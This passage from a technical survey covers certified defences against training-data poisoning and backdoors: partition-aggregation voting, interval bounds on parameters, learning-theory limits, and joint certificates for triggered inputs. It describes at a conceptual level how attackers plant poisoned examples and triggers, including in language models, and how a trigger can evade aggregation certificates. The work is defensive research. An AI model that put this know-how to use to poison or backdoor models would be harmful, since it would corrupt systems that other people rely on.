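| GTSRB | 50 | about 780 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |

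Nine changes to CIFAR-10 amount to 0.018% of its training images, while the targeted attack by Geiping and colleagues poisoned 500 images. A radius of 500 requires at least 1,000 models, and with that many, the vote is correct less than half the time even without an attack.

The certificates are much stronger if the adversary can only change labels. All the models can then share features learned from the whole set of unlabelled images, and only the labels need to be divided among them. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, this version reached 89.0% accuracy, and its certified accuracy was still 50% at 392 changed labels.

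These figures date from 2020, but partition aggregation is still a standard baseline. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) compares its certificates for differentially private training against those of partition-aggregation ensembles, with 100 models on CIFAR-10 and up to 200 on MNIST. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes a direct successor, Finite Aggregation, which obtains larger radii by using each example to train several models.

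According to the *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if an accurate prediction requires n clean examples, a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. If the conjecture is true, both aggregation methods are optimal up to a constant factor, as long as their base models learn from as few examples as possible. Better certificates would then have to come mainly from more data-efficient learning.

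The radius is a number of examples, which suits attacks whose success depends on how many examples are poisoned rather than on their share of the dataset. If the dataset grows tenfold, a developer can train ten times as many models on parts of the same size, and the radius also grows about tenfold if the vote shares stay similar. Covering the 250 planted documents of Souly and colleagues with a 70 to 30 vote would take 1,250 models. For language models this would take a lot of compute, since every query would have to go through all 1,250 models, each trained on 0.08% of the text. The method also needs a fixed set of possible answers to vote on, which free-form text lacks.

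### Bounding every parameter that training could reach

Another approach keeps a single model and calculates where poisoning could have taken its parameters. In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) maintain an interval for each parameter throughout training. At each step, their algorithm does the following:

1. Bound every example's gradient over all parameter values in the current intervals.
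2. For each parameter, add the largest and smallest effects that the permitted number of poisoned examples in the batch could have.
3. Widen the intervals to include every possible update.

If the adversary may insert arbitrary examples, training must also clip each gradient, because otherwise one example could have an unlimited effect. After training, the algorithm bounds the network's outputs on x over the final intervals. The prediction is certified if the lowest possible score of the predicted class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class. This argument also holds for nonconvex objectives, because the intervals track the training steps without assuming that training reaches a good solution.

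However, the intervals can become far wider than the true range. This can happen even with a convex loss such as ½(w − z)², whose gradient is w − z. With a step size of 0.01, each step of gradient descent shrinks the gap between different runs, so the true range of w never exceeds 0.02 if the adversary shifts z by at most 1 in 1% of each batch. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for this shrinking, because it combines the smallest w with the gradient at the largest w, and vice versa. At each step, an interval of width W therefore grows to 1.01W + 0.0002, whereas a true range of width W becomes 0.99W + 0.0002. After 100 steps, the computed width is 0.034 and the true width is 0.013. After 1,000 steps, they are about 420 and 0.02.

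Depth adds to the problem because the effects of the layers multiply. If ten layers each multiply a signal by a weight between 0.9 and 1.1, the result can be between 0.35 and 2.6 times the original. The algorithm also chooses the worst poisoned examples separately for each parameter, although no single attack could be the worst for all of them. Sosnin and colleagues report that useful bounds often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual. Larger batches help because the attacker can poison only a fixed number of examples per batch, so each poisoned example has less influence.

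On MNIST with changed labels, these certificates never beat partition aggregation with 3,000 models. But they apply to one ordinary model, which makes them more practical for short fine-tuning runs. In one test, Sosnin and colleagues fine-tuned the last part of a network on retinal scans, in batches of 6,000, half of them from a new disease class. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy when fewer than about 600 labels per batch were wrong.

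### How much targeted poisoning can a learner withstand?

The methods described so far certify a prediction after training, but they give no guarantee in advance of how many predictions will be both correct and certified. Most learning theory results on this question assume realisable data, meaning that some classifier in a known class labels all clean data correctly. The adversary can do everything allowed under strong contamination and also knows the test input.

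In *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) prove that in this setting every class learnable from clean data is also learnable with certificates if the number of poisoned examples b grows more slowly than the sample size n. Their learner trains about √(bn) models on √(n/b) examples each and combines their predictions by vote. With n = 1,000,000 and b = 100, there are 10,000 models with 100 examples each, and the adversary can poison the data of at most 1% of them. As n grows, each model gets more data and the share of poisoned models falls.

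If b is a constant fraction of n, the same paper shows that an adversary can make almost every prediction wrong, even for classifiers that divide three-dimensional space by a plane through the origin. The clean inputs lie on two horizontal circles, one above the origin with positive labels and one below it with negative labels. To attack an input on the upper circle, the adversary flips the labels on a short arc around it and on the opposite arc of the lower circle. A tilted plane fits the altered data perfectly. A learner that becomes arbitrarily accurate as its data grow must eventually learn this plane and misclassify the attacked input.

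*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) still gives a useful guarantee for constant ε. Its learner has an error of at most order Vε on realisable data, where V is the VC dimension of the class. There is no contradiction, because the learner does not become arbitrarily accurate as n grows. It trains about 7εn models on roughly 1/(7ε) examples each, a sample size that does not depend on n. With n = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1%, it trains 7,000 models on about 143 examples each. The adversary can change at most 1,000 votes, so a correct prediction is safe if more than 4,500 models support it.

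In general, no learner can guarantee an error of lower order than Vε. If V rare inputs each have probability ε/2 and their labels are unrelated, the adversary can usually replace every training copy of a rare target, so the learner has to guess its label. With V = 100 and ε = 0.1%, the rare inputs make up 5% of the distribution, and guessing gives an error of about 2.5%. For large neural networks, V can be in the millions, so this worst-case bound is informative only for extremely small ε.

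Noisy labels make the problem harder. If all examples have the same input and each label is a coin toss that comes up 1 with probability close to ½, a deterministic learner must switch from predicting 0 to predicting 1 at some point as the share of ones rises. Near that point, an adversary who knows the next toss can force the wrong prediction by changing about √n of the n examples, which is 0.1% when n is a million. Hanneke and colleagues use this kind of argument to show that a deterministic learner's error can be at least twice OPT, the lowest error in the class. They also give a deterministic learner whose error is at most a constant times OPT, plus a term of order Vε.

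Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) show in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that a randomised learner does better. It can keep its error within order √(Vε) of OPT, up to logarithmic factors, and this rate is optimal. The learner picks a classifier at random, favouring those with few training errors. The guarantee can hold even if the adversary sees the random bits before poisoning the data. With V = 100 and ε = 0.01%, √(Vε) is 0.1, while the realisable rate is 0.01.

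### Certifying that a prediction is correct

Balcan and colleagues go further and certify correctness. A robustly reliable learner returns a label and a level ε and guarantees that the label is correct if the true classifier belongs to the known class and the adversary changed at most a fraction ε of the sample.

The true classifier makes no errors on clean data, so it makes at most εn errors on the corrupted sample. If all classifiers with at most εn errors agree on x, their label must be right. Suppose that, in a sample of 10,000, the best classifier that labels x positive makes 20 errors and the best that labels it negative makes 320. A negative label could be right only if the adversary had changed at least 320 examples. The learner therefore returns "positive" with a guarantee that holds up to ε = 3.19%.

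Consider linear classifiers on data spread uniformly over a d-dimensional ball, with 1% corruption and a sampling error of 0.1%. The learner fails to give a guarantee on at most a fraction π√d × 0.021 of inputs. This bound is about 20% for d = 9 and 66% for d = 100. Up to sampling error, no learner that always meets the definition can give guarantees on more inputs.

In general, this method requires finding the classifier with the fewest training errors, so nonconvexity matters again. If the search misses the best classifier that labels x negative, it overestimates how many training errors such a classifier must make. The learner may then output a level that is too high, making the certificate false. In partition aggregation, poor optimisation only makes predictions less accurate.

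Very flexible models cause another problem. If two classifiers both fit the sample perfectly but disagree on x, the learner has to abstain, so a network that can memorise either label for x would abstain almost everywhere outside its training set. *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (Blum and Saless, 2024) modifies the definition, using regularisation, so that the learner can still give guarantees in such cases.

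The table summarises what each result requires.

| Result | Clean data | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody: small error if b grows slowly enough | Realisable | Polynomial if the base learner is and b is at most n^(1−c) for some c > 0 |
| Hanneke and colleagues: error of order Vε | Realisable | Proportional to the base learner's time |
| Hanneke and colleagues: constant × OPT + order Vε | Any | Depends on a base learner for noisy data, which may be inefficient |
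| Chornomaz and colleagues: OPT + order √(Vε) | Any | Random choice from the whole class, which may be intractable |
| Balcan and colleagues: correctness in general | Realisable, with a weaker version for other data | Efficient only with a method for minimising training errors |
| Balcan and colleagues: correctness for linear classifiers | Realisable and log-concave, with corrupted positions chosen at random | Polynomial |

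### The same input with a trigger

A certificate for a clean image does not cover the same image with a trigger added, because that is a different input. The unused coordinate from the previous section shows how much the predictions on the two inputs can differ. Suppose that 100 such linear models vote by the sign of their predictions. A model learns to respond to the unused coordinate only if its part of the training data contains a planted example. With five planted examples, at most five models respond, so the trigger fails.

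An attacker who knows the hash function can place one example in each of 90 parts. All 100 models may still classify a clean image correctly, so that prediction has a radius of about 50. When the trigger is added, 90 models vote for the attacker's label, and the new prediction has a radius of about 40. This certificate is valid, since 40 further changes to the training data could not reverse the vote. But the attacker has already made 90 changes, so a large radius does not show that the data are clean.

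Even when the number of poisoned examples is within the radius, a certificate for the triggered input guarantees only the label that clean training would have given it. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states the necessary assumption that the trigger would not fool a model trained without poison. Adversarial examples show that this assumption often fails.

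Ruling out backdoors therefore requires a joint certificate, which covers every permitted change to the training data together with every permitted trigger. Sosnin and colleagues can compute one by letting the input vary along with the parameters. In their retinal scan test, certified accuracy fell below 50% without any poisoning when triggers could change each pixel by at most 0.009, though tighter output bounds might improve this. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks* derives joint certificates from differential privacy, and *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) also addresses backdoors. Joint certificates require the defender to specify the possible triggers in advance, as does the adversarial training that Manoj and Blum analyse.
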